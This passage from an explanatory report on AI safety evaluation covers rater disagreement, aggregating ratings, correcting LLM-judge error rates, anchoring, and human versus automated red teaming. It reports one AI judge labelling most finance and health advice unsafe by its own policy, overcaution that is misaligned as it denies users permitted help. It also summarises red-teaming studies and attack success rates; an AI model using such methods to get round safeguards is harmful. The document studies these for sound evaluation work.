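Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose two raters give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 2. They never disagree about which response is better, yet alpha is −0.5, because the average squared difference is 2.67 between marks for the same response and about 1.78 between marks across the whole set.

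This is probably close to what happened. C gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the 170 responses that A marked 4, but also to 92 per cent of all responses. The ICC for boundaries, which separates out differences in strictness, is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists agreed a little about which responses were better.

On the printed rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C's average of 4.73 means that C saw less harm than A or B did. Jafari and colleagues, however, treat high scores on the harm factors as indicating *more* harm, and cite them as evidence that C was consistently strict. If the psychiatrists used the rubric as printed, that argument fails. C's view could still be coherent, since a response can be both harmless and inadequate, but it would differ from the one the paper describes.

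The narrow spread of marks also lowers the coefficients. All three psychiatrists averaged between 3.9 and 4.8 on the harm factors, so they had few clearly dangerous responses to agree on.

The panel is too small to show whether a disagreement came from the raters' philosophies or from other differences between them. Jafari and colleagues also chose psychiatrists with different specialisms and orientations, which may have produced more disagreement than a random choice would have. The psychiatrists were interviewed after rating the responses, and could have made some of their decisions sound more orderly than they were. Nobody rated a response twice, so the study can't estimate how many differences were slips. Some remarks instead suggest that missing context led to disagreement. For example, B said that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the response, and that two raters might imagine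 different people.

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication. They have shown that trained psychiatrists who share a rubric can produce ratings too inconsistent to serve as ground truth, which is a reason to check expert ratings before averaging them. The claim that no better rubric could have helped is much less secure, because clinicians using the VERA-MH rubric agreed far more closely. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) explains that this rubric covers fairly specific chatbot actions, such as detecting a possible risk, clarifying it and guiding the user to human care.

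### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

A much larger set of ratings offers less support for the idea that doctors divide into camps. The HealthBench benchmark (Arora et al., 2025) includes physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on whether an AI system's answer meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had only two raters.

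Arora and colleagues report agreement between physicians of 55 to 75 per cent. This is lower than the 77.5 per cent implied by the split, probably because their measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. Since 77 per cent of verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance, so agreement of 77.5 per cent gives a kappa of roughly 0.37.

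Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variance in verdicts, and the criterion being applied explained 15.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 per cent as inconsistency in how physicians judge particular cases. But their model has no term for the case itself, so this remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed implies that disagreement still makes up about 60 per cent of the total variance.

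A framework like C's would make a physician strict about some criteria and not others. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half, which suggests that such differences account for about 8 per cent of the variance. That is more than general strictness accounts for, but most of the disagreement has some other source.

Missing context is the best candidate explanation the researchers found for the disagreement. In a separate group decision, physicians had already classified the kind of uncertainty in the user's question for 8,526 cases. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. Where the uncertainty was purely medical, so that no further detail from the user could have resolved it, they disagreed on 13.4 per cent. Evidently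 it was no harder for them to agree on how a chatbot should handle open medical questions than settled ones.

This isn't an experiment, and the groups of questions may differ in other ways, including the criteria physicians applied to them. The classification also explains only 3.4 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Slips may account for much of the rest, but the data can't confirm this because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

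HealthBench doesn't show a strong link between high stakes and disagreement either. Physicians disagreed on 25.8 per cent of cases about emergency referrals, the second-highest rate of seven subjects, but the rates for all seven were between 19 and 30 per cent.

### Raters' backgrounds in DICES and DIVE

If differences in values come partly from experience, people with similar backgrounds should agree more with each other than with outsiders. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough ratings to check this. The researchers had 123 people in the United States answer 16 safety questions about each of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A rater's overall verdict on a conversation was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question.

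Some groups of raters agreed among themselves more than others, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a reliability coefficient, while White raters agreed most by two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

The gap between the crowd and the in-house safety experts was clearer. The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed for 34 per cent of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30 per cent, and the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a company standard that ordinary people don't share. Majority voting may also have widened the gap, because a conversation that 45 of the remaining 104 raters considered unsafe would get the label "safe". Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate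 sincere differences of belief from carelessness, poor task design or bad items.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, has 637 raters from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, with about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Raters scored how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, though the researchers had deliberately selected pairs that had split earlier raters.

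The average differences between groups were small. When raters judged harm to themselves, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap was between Black and White raters, at 0.57, while the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was only 0.503. When raters judged harm to others, the gaps narrowed to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other 39 per cent more than with raters outside their group, a pattern that neither age nor ethnicity alone fully captured. Even so, a rater's background is a poor predictor of how they will rate a single image.

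Small average differences between groups of raters can still change whether a particular image is judged unsafe. For each prompt-image pair, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the pairs that only the group's average marked as unsafe. They found 24 to 28 such pairs for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups, among the 450 pairs that concerned bias.

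These counts may exaggerate the groups' influence. With about 32 ratings per pair and five ethnic groups, each group supplied only about six ratings, so repeated draws of five include nearly the same people each time. An image might therefore be counted as unsafe to Latinx raters because of the views of about six people. Running the same simulation with raters assigned to groups at random would show how many such pairs arise by chance.

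Rastogi and colleagues also found that raters trained in safety policy missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. This is partly because the researchers gave priority to pairs that the original submitter had called unsafe and that most of the policy raters had passed, so the dataset contains an unusually large share of images that policy raters don't flag.

### Whether disagreement is signal or error

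Some researchers think organisations should preserve disagreement because it contains information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that texts with low agreement still help to train systems that detect offensive language, which suggests that people did not label them at random. It recommends settling disputes that come from unclear instructions, but not forcing agreement on social judgements. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Sandri and colleagues in which subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language. Raters who compare chatbots' answers also differ in taste. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), they often disagree about an answer's length and layout, and about whether a refusal was right.

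Other evidence suggests that much disagreement is avoidable. Detailed guidelines can raise agreement considerably, physicians disagree twice as often when a question lacks information, and the demographic differences in DIVE are small. A rater's consistency also doesn't prove that she is applying a principle. If she has misunderstood the rubric, she will probably misapply it in the same way 360 times, and she may still explain her ratings coherently.

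The best way to handle disagreement depends on what the raters are judging. Nobody can correct a rater's sense of offence by looking something up. But whether three days of dizziness can be a sign of a stroke is a factual question, and a nurse who thinks it can't be is wrong. Medical safety involves both kinds of judgement, because the nurses must also decide how much needless alarm is acceptable. The company should ask about the two separately, so that it can correct errors of fact without overruling anyone's values.

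### Turning 1, 5 and 5 into a decision

The company still needs a decision about each answer. Suppose three nurses rate the reply about the dizzy father on the psychiatrists' scale for severity of harm, where 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. They give it 1, 5 and 5. The company passes answers that score at least 3.5.

| Method | Result | Decision |
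|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | Pass |
| Majority or median | 5 | Pass |
| Model of rater accuracy | 36% chance of harm if the best rater gave the 1, and 6% if another did | Block or pass |
| Arbitration | Another clinician's mark | Depends on the clinician |
| Jury with two of three seats for people who share the dissenter's view | Mean of 1, 1 and 5, or 2.33 | Block |
| Whole distribution | One in three expects severe harm | Send to a specialist |
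| Veto for any mark of 1 | One severe mark | Block |

Taking the mean treats all steps on the scale as equally important, so moving from "death likely" to "major decline" counts as much as moving from a minor omission to none. It also hides disagreement. Marks of 3, 4 and 4 have the same mean as 1, 5 and 5, about 3.7, so both answers would fail if the pass mark were 4. Majority voting ignores the dissenter's mark, however severe it is. This is sensible if she made a mistake, but very risky if she is the only nurse who noticed that the symptoms could mean a stroke.

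In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight raters by accuracy without knowing the correct labels in advance. In a simple version, the analyst provisionally treats the majority labels as correct and uses them to estimate each rater's hit rate and false alarm rate. The analyst then recalculates the probability that each answer is harmful, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and uses these probabilities to update the accuracy estimates. The two steps are repeated until the figures stop changing.

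For the table, suppose that 10 per cent of answers are harmful. The best nurse catches 90 per cent of them and the other two catch 50 per cent each, while all three wrongly flag 5 per cent of acceptable answers. A mark of 1 counts as a flag and a 5 as a pass. If only the best nurse flags the answer, the odds that it is harmful are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.05) × (0.5 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.55

which is a probability of 36 per cent. If only one of the others flags it, the probability is about 6 per cent. A company that considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a needless block should block anything above 10 per cent, so its decision depends on who dissented.

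Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each answer has one true label and that raters make their errors independently. If two nurses tend to miss the same problems, the model will take their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. The model would correctly learn that a 2 for boundaries from psychiatrist C reveals little about any particular response, but it would also discard C's claim that nearly all of the responses lacked something necessary.

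Arbitration brings in another person to settle a disagreement, and the arbitrator may read both sides' reasons first, as in STAR. The arbitrator can catch a slip or a misreading of the rule, but if the raters disagree because their values differ, the arbitrator's own values decide the result.

Deliberation, in which the raters discuss the answer themselves, has similar strengths. Jafari and colleagues doubt that either method could have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that a long discussion may produce conformity, that settling the dispute would require someone to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that there may be no correct answer to find. These are good reasons not to force agreement, but discussion is still worthwhile because it could have revealed that A and C were reading the boundaries scale differently. The company could have its nurses mark each answer privately before and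 after the discussion, and note what changed their minds. A nurse who gives no reason for changing her mark may only have given in to her colleagues, whereas one who cites a symptom that a colleague pointed out has probably corrected an error.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets an organisation choose explicitly whose judgements count. It trains a model to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. The organisation allocates seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. A program fills the seats with matching people from the dataset and averages their predicted labels. It does this repeatedly and reports the median of the averages.

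In a trial by Gordon and colleagues, 18 moderators of online communities chose the make-up of juries that would judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed 14 per cent of the decisions. The researchers point out that majority voting also favours some people's views, but without anyone having chosen whose views to favour.

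The jurors' votes are only predictions, and predictions for small groups may be unreliable. Non-binary people, for example, made up at most about 3 per cent of the original mix, since a 31.5-fold increase can't take their share of a jury above 100 per cent. The method also doesn't determine who should be on the jury. For the dizzy father, the company might choose stroke specialists, family doctors or carers of elderly parents, and each jury could reach a different verdict.

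Keeping the whole distribution of marks postpones the choice. The company could send any answer with widely split marks to a specialist, much as Jafari and colleagues recommend using disagreement to trigger human review. But Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. Three nurses also give only a rough estimate of how many would disagree. If one of the three gives a 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such nurses who would do so runs from about 1 to 91 per cent.

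A veto suits severe harms because it needs only one person to notice the problem. Suppose three nurses each catch half of the severe harms and wrongly give 5 per cent of acceptable answers a score of 1, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote catches 50 per cent of the harms and blocks fewer than 1 per cent of acceptable answers. A veto catches 87.5 per cent of the harms but blocks 14 per cent of acceptable answers, and with ten nurses it would block 40 per cent.

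The company can reduce this problem by treating a 1 as a temporary block until a specialist asks the nurse for her reason. If she misread the message, she can withdraw the 1 and the answer passes. If she gave the 1 because the father might be 80 and have heart disease, the chatbot should have asked about his age and health before suggesting a cause.

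## Dividing the work between people and AI systems

Having a specialist review every severe mark takes time, and the health company may want to test tens of thousands of answers before each release. It could use software to write the test questions, rate the answers or sort the results. These jobs call for different kinds of judgement, so a company that automates one may have good reason to keep people on another.

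### Levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each stage to a different degree. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At middle levels, the machine suggests an action and waits for approval, or goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level, the machine acts on its own.

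*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale for red teaming. On this scale, a step is automated if an AI agent completes it without anyone reviewing each output, augmented if the agent makes a proposal and a person accepts, edits or rejects it, and reserved if a person works without the agent's help.

| Step | Level | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Generating tests | Augmented | AI proposes messages, and the tester picks, edits or ignores them |
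| Reading replies and choosing the next move | Reserved | The tester does this alone |
| Judging outputs | Augmented | AI flags possible failures, and the tester confirms or dismisses them |
| Writing the report | Augmented | AI drafts it, and the tester revises it |
| Grouping findings from many sessions | Automated | AI sorts them by type |
| Interpreting the results | Reserved | Staff responsible for the system decide which findings matter |

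Park and colleagues chose this division after 15 meetings with three online retail practitioners, and they accept that other divisions are possible. Many evaluations automate far more. In the experiment on the wording of red-teaming instructions, for example, AI systems wrote the attacks and scored the responses.

The health company's nurses spend so much time reading answers that judging is the step the company is most tempted to automate fully. If an AI judge rates 50,000 answers and nobody reviews the individual ratings, the company needs another way to find out how often the judge is wrong.

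### Correcting an AI judge's failure rate

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate an LLM judge. Several people rate each output in a sample, and evaluators combine the ratings for each output into a single "gold" label. The evaluators then measure how often the judge agrees with these labels, and treat high agreement as a sign that the judge can replace human raters.

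It is more useful to measure two kinds of agreement separately. Sensitivity here means the judge's hit rate (not d′), and specificity is one minus its false alarm rate. The judge's observed failure rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

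true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 20 per cent of answers and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true rate of overconfident answers is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5 per cent. Among 2,000 answers, 250 are overconfident, and the judge flags 225 of them. It also flags 175 of the 1,750 acceptable answers, for a total of 400.

An uncorrected rate can also make two systems look more alike than they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that accepts 30 per cent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. A system that is never correct would then score 30 per cent and one that is always correct would score 90 per cent, so the measured difference between any two systems would be two fifths smaller than the real one.

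Yet *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that researchers routinely publish judges' scores without a correction or a confidence interval. The interval matters because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calculates from human-labelled answers. If the health company estimated them from 100 overconfident and 100 acceptable answers, then had the judge rate 1,000 new ones, the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 12.5 per cent would run from about 5 to 20 per cent. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most answers are acceptable. Labelling 500 acceptable answers instead of 100 would narrow the interval to between 8 and 17 per cent.

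A poor judge makes the estimate much less certain. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the smaller this divisor is, the more it magnifies any error in the observed rate. The divisor is 0.8 in the example, 0.3 for a judge with 0.65 on both measures, and zero for a judge that guesses at random.

The correction can give impossible results. With the same error rates, it would turn the 7.5 per cent from the company's first trial into −3 per cent, because false alarms alone should have produced a flag rate above 7.5 per cent.

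A judge's error rates may also differ between models, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* distinguishes calibration shared by all models from calibration specific to each one. Suppose 12.5 per cent of answers from both the old and the new version of the chatbot are overconfident, but the new version writes longer answers, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.8. The judge flags 28.75 per cent of the new answers. If the company corrects this figure using the judge's error rates for the old version, it gets about 23 per cent and wrongly concludes that the new version is overconfident nearly twice as often.

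In the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, another method that Guerdan and colleagues discuss, the judge rates every answer and people rate a random sample of them. The method does not require estimating the two error rates. Suppose the judge flags 20 per cent of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 400, it flags 21 per cent and the nurses flag 13 per cent. The company subtracts the 8-point difference from 20 per cent and gets an estimate of 12 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites simulations in which a refined version of this method had its biggest advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor.

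### When the human labels contain errors

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the labels contain errors, the result will too.

Suppose one nurse labels 4,000 answers, of which 500 are truly overconfident. With the hit rate of 80 per cent and false alarm rate of 10 per cent from the earlier example, she flags 400 overconfident answers and 350 acceptable ones. The judge is more accurate, with sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and its errors are independent of hers. Measured against her labels, however, its sensitivity appears to be only 53 per cent, because it flags 395 of the 750 answers she flagged. Its specificity appears to be 88 per cent.

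With these apparent error rates, the correction changes the judge's 20 per cent to 18.75 per cent, which is the share of answers the nurse flagged. The correction works as designed, but it estimates the share she would report rather than the true share of 12.5 per cent.

The result is worse if the company takes the error rates from a batch in which harm is more common. If half of the answers the nurse labelled had been overconfident, the judge's apparent sensitivity would have been 81 per cent and its apparent specificity 75 per cent. Adjusting the observed 20 per cent with these figures would give −8 per cent.

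If the nurse and the judge both miss unsupported claims in well-written answers, the judge will seem more accurate than it is. The company therefore needs better labels for checking a judge than for everyday rating, such as verdicts from several clinicians who had no time limit and looked up the medical facts.

### When several ratings are defensible

More careful labelling doesn't help when an answer has no single correct label. Guerdan and colleagues note that human ratings vary because raters make mistakes or interpret the task differently, and also because the form may require them to pick one rating when they consider two reasonable. For example, a rater who can choose only "overconfident" or "acceptable" can't record that both seem reasonable.

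Making raters pick one label can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 nurses rate the reply that blames an inner-ear problem for the father's dizziness. Thirty think only "overconfident" is defensible, 20 think only "acceptable" is, and 50 think both are. If 40 of those 50 choose "acceptable" when they have to pick one, the final count is 40 for "overconfident" and 60 for "acceptable", so the majority label is "acceptable".

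Suppose an AI judge, asked many times, divides in the same way as the nurses but usually picks "overconfident" when both ratings seem reasonable. It flags the reply 70 per cent of the time, so its majority verdict counts as an error even though its underlying assessment matches theirs. Another judge that never treats both ratings as reasonable might flag the reply 40 per cent of the time, matching the nurses' choices perfectly but missing the ambiguity that half of them saw.

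Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable. In the example, 80 of the 100 nurses would select "overconfident". If the company blocked any reply for which at least half of its nurses selected that option, it would block this one. If each nurse had to pick only one option, just 40 per cent would choose "overconfident", and the same cut-off would let the reply through.

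In one experiment, five commercial models judged toxic comments. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The experiment used only one dataset, and toxicity is an unusually contested concept, so the gap may be smaller for medical facts. The second method's model of raters also assumes that they all make slips at the same rate and choose between reasonable options in the same way, which is doubtful given how much the psychiatrists differed in strictness. A company that has already collected forced choices can't recover the raters' full views without further evidence about how they chose.

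### How consistent AI judges are

Researchers can test without human labels whether a judge gives the same verdict when only the wording changes. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge responses on six yes-or-no criteria, including safety, helpfulness and whether the response gave enough warnings. One set of 300 responses concerned automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another set of 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The judges saw each response in English and in five machine translations.

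The table shows how consistently each judge answered "Is the response safe?" across the six languages. It gives Krippendorff's alpha, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Judge | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) |
| GPT-4o mini | undefined (100%) | 0.50 (85%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) |
| Command A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) |
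| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) |

The health company would pick GPT-4o mini if it chose a judge by raw agreement on advice, but that model gave every response the same verdict. Its alpha there is therefore undefined, and it couldn't have told a dangerous answer from a safe one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement and the highest alpha. It called most of the advice unsafe because, by its reasoning, a language model shouldn't give any advice in regulated fields. The company rejected that policy when it built a health chatbot, so to use this judge it would have to state in the rubric that a chatbot may give health advice.

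Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the judges often disagreed with each other, more on some criteria than others, so a majority vote among several models doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Some of the inconsistency may come from translations that changed the meaning, and the judges were mostly small, cheap models that are weaker than the best available now.

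Language can also affect published attack success rates. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in four Indian languages and counted an attack as successful if Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the response 4 or 5. Attacks on one model succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time in Hindi but 23.2 per cent in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that a low rate may reflect poor Punjabi rather than good safety training, because a short or incoherent response is less likely to count as harmful. Gemini's errors could also widen the gap if it misses more harmful responses in Punjabi than in Hindi.

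With a cut-off like this one, agreement on the graded marks can differ from agreement on whether an attack succeeded. Suppose a nurse and a judge rate 100 responses from 1 to 5. If the nurse gives only 1s and 4s and the judge always marks one point higher, they never give the same mark but always agree on which attacks succeeded. If they match exactly on 80 responses and one gives a 3 and the other a 4 on the remaining 20, their marks are much closer, but they disagree about the success of one attack in five. A company that reports a success rate should therefore check agreement at the cut-off it uses, and check agreement on the graded marks separately if it also reports average severity.

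AI agents that use tools are harder to judge, because a rater has to assess what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stops an agent's task just before a risky step and has the model under test write its next thought and action. A panel of AI judges then answers three separate questions: how well the thought recognises the risk, on a scale from not noticing it to predicting its consequences; what kind of action the model took, such as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation or refusing; and whether the action was safe.

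The separate questions matter because a model can identify a risk and still go ahead. They also keep refusals from automatically counting as good behaviour, because Shang and colleagues built pairs of scenarios in which the agent could safely do what the user wanted in one but not in the other. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases when a safe way existed and in 27 to 40 per cent when none did.

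Shang and colleagues validated the panel's main labels against human annotations. Human agreement with these labels would support using the panel for the same task, but that task is easier than everyday monitoring for two reasons. The judges who assessed safety received a written explanation of the risk in each scenario, so they didn't have to discover it. If the health company built an agent that could cancel prescriptions, nobody would have written such an explanation for a real customer's request. The headline results also exclude responses on which the panel reached no majority, which are probably the hardest to judge.

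### Anchoring on the AI's suggestion

A company could show the judge's verdicts to the nurses and ask them to correct any mistakes, instead of letting the judge decide alone. The nurses' labels would then no longer be independent of the judge's, because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 online workers, who labelled themes in quotations from community discussions of subjects such as vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 as plain suggestions, as suggestions marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

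The suggestions didn't speed up the work, although the researchers had predicted they would. In the main dataset, people took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without help and between 66 and 91 seconds with it. Only the assisted groups answered a question about the quality of the suggestions, which probably took up some of the extra time. The assisted workers generally felt more confident. They often accepted the suggestions, and this changed the distribution of labels significantly.

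When the researchers used the assisted labels as ground truth, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. Suppose a nurse working alone would disagree with the judge on 20 per cent of answers. If she sees the judge's verdicts and adopts them on half of those answers, disagreement falls to 10 per cent, although the judge hasn't changed.

This experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task had several plausible answers, and some workers may have corrected a slip after seeing a suggestion. The assisted groups also didn't fail basic checks of understanding significantly more often. Some people may have checked a suggestion and agreed with it, which isn't automation bias. But even well-considered agreement shouldn't be used to validate the judge that prompted it. The health company should have its nurses record their own verdicts before it shows them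 the judge's.

### Two designs for shared testing

Park and colleagues built a tool based on the division of labour in the table above. In February 2026, they tried it on 71 students from one course at an American university, most of whom were new to red teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes trying to make a shopping assistant fail without AI help and 12 minutes trying with it. About half had the AI help first.

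With AI help, the students' average attack success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. They also tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack each, up from 2.5. However, the class as a whole had already tried every kind of attack on the researchers' list without help. The tool may therefore be more useful to an organiser with three testers than to one with 71.

These success rates depend on the students' own verdicts, and the AI could have influenced those too. It flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. The students chose the same failure category as the AI in 264 of these cases, and they submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unedited. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the students relied on its assessments.

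The students counted only 51 of the assisted attempts as successes, so they must have accepted the AI's verdicts far less often than they kept its categories. But about 37 wrongly accepted flags would be enough to explain the entire increase in successes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks and changed judgements could both have contributed, and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which version produced them.

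Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time in the assisted version and 4.4 per cent in the unassisted one. This result is more encouraging, since the students may have learned from the AI's suggestions, as some said they had. But it has the same problem, because the AI also checked these messages and students may simply have recorded more of them as successes. Other students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and one started writing messages in the AI's style.

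The four practitioners who later reviewed the results wanted to evaluate the AI helpers as well as the shopping assistant. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Evaluating the helpers is necessary because a fall in the failure rate could come from an update to the software that flags failures. The helpers and the shopping assistant also both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they might share blind spots.

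In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) present software that rewrites a test prompt as a particular persona might put it, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They first ran it without human testers against six models. The established automated method they compared it with succeeded 15.3 per cent of the time on average. Adding expert personas that the software generated raised this to 22.3 per cent. Generated personas of ordinary users reached only 16.0 per cent but produced the most varied prompts.

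"Varied" here means that the prompts shared fewer words, which doesn't guarantee that they exposed different failures. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the responses, so the comparison also depends on its errors as a judge, which were not measured.

In the second part, 11 practitioners wrote their own personas and edited the prompts that the software produced. They found its suggestions useful mainly for getting past repetitive ideas, and often developed a suggestion in a different direction instead of following it. People who edited the prompts more had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). These results are only suggestive because the sample was so small, and making more edits also gives a person more chances to succeed.

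The study can't show how much the tool helped, because everyone worked by hand first, then with a list of attack categories, and finally with personas, and they had three times as long with the personas. One participant observed that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. The health company could use a persona of a 75-year-old patient to get more test questions, but it would still need a real patient of that age to notice what the persona gets wrong.

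### Comparing people with automated attacks

The largest comparison of human and automated testing uses data from Crucible, a website where people attack protected language models in security puzzles. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation did best on puzzles that reward systematic search or pattern matching, while manual work sometimes did better on puzzles that needed creative reasoning. The manual success rate was higher on five of the 30 puzzles, though very few people had used automation on some of these.

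A person chose to write or run the program in every attempt in the "automated" group, and 187 of the group's 347 combinations of user and puzzle also included manual sessions. These mixed attempts succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, and the purely automated ones 76.9 per cent. People who can write or run such programs may also be better at the puzzles. Users weren't assigned to a method at random, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the skill and persistence of the people who chose it.

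The researchers also had to infer who had used automation. They classified very long sessions as automated and very short ones as manual by rule, and used two AI judges for many of the less obvious cases. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. As with the jailbreak that got 392 tries per request, more attempts mean a better chance of at least one success. That is a genuine advantage of automation, but it doesn't mean that each attempt is better. (Mulla and colleagues also work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.)

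These puzzles have an unambiguous goal, so the website can verify success automatically. When a program sends hundreds of messages to the health chatbot, however, a person or an automated judge has to decide whether each answer is overconfident. A judge with a specificity of 0.9 would wrongly count about 47 of 472 acceptable answers as successful attacks. The advantage of automated search should therefore carry over best to failures that a simple check can confirm, such as revealing a password.

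### Speed against skill and agency

Automation may also change the people who work with it. Zhang and colleagues object to treating human time mainly as something to minimise. They argue that automation should make testers more skilled, preserve their ability to make meaningful decisions about the work, and let them adapt tests to a particular community or product. For example, companies could use automation to produce variations on an expert's prompt or to introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually.

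Their main evidence is an analogy with content moderation, which companies automated to review more posts at lower cost. Automated systems wrongly flagged acceptable posts, including some on LGBTQ+ topics, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such errors can take up moderators' time and distract them from real harm. A nurse who has to review every flag from an AI judge faces a similar risk, since most flags will be false alarms when overconfident answers are rare.

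The evidence that AI help erodes skill is weaker so far. One of Park and colleagues' students reported not thinking much about the reports when the AI was helping, which fits the concern about agency. But 12 minutes is far too short to lose a skill, and other students said they had learned new tactics. A company could check for a loss of skill by having testers work without AI help every few months and comparing their results with their earlier ones.

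The efficiency argument is strong where human review adds little. If a judge can recognise a stock refusal almost perfectly, a nurse has little reason to read 5,000 of them. The health company could leave such cases to the judge and send the nurses the answers on which the judge's verdict changes between runs. It should also send them a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, without showing them the verdicts. Without this sample, the nurses will never see the failures that the judge consistently passes, and the company won't be able to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

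## Working conditions and the handling of findings

If an AI judge takes over reviewing the stock refusals, the health company's testers and nurses will spend more time on difficult conversations. A tester who checks how the chatbot answers someone considering suicide has to write as that person, and keep going when the chatbot offers help. The work may harm her, and it protects patients only if someone acts on what she finds.

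### Producing the harm instead of reviewing it

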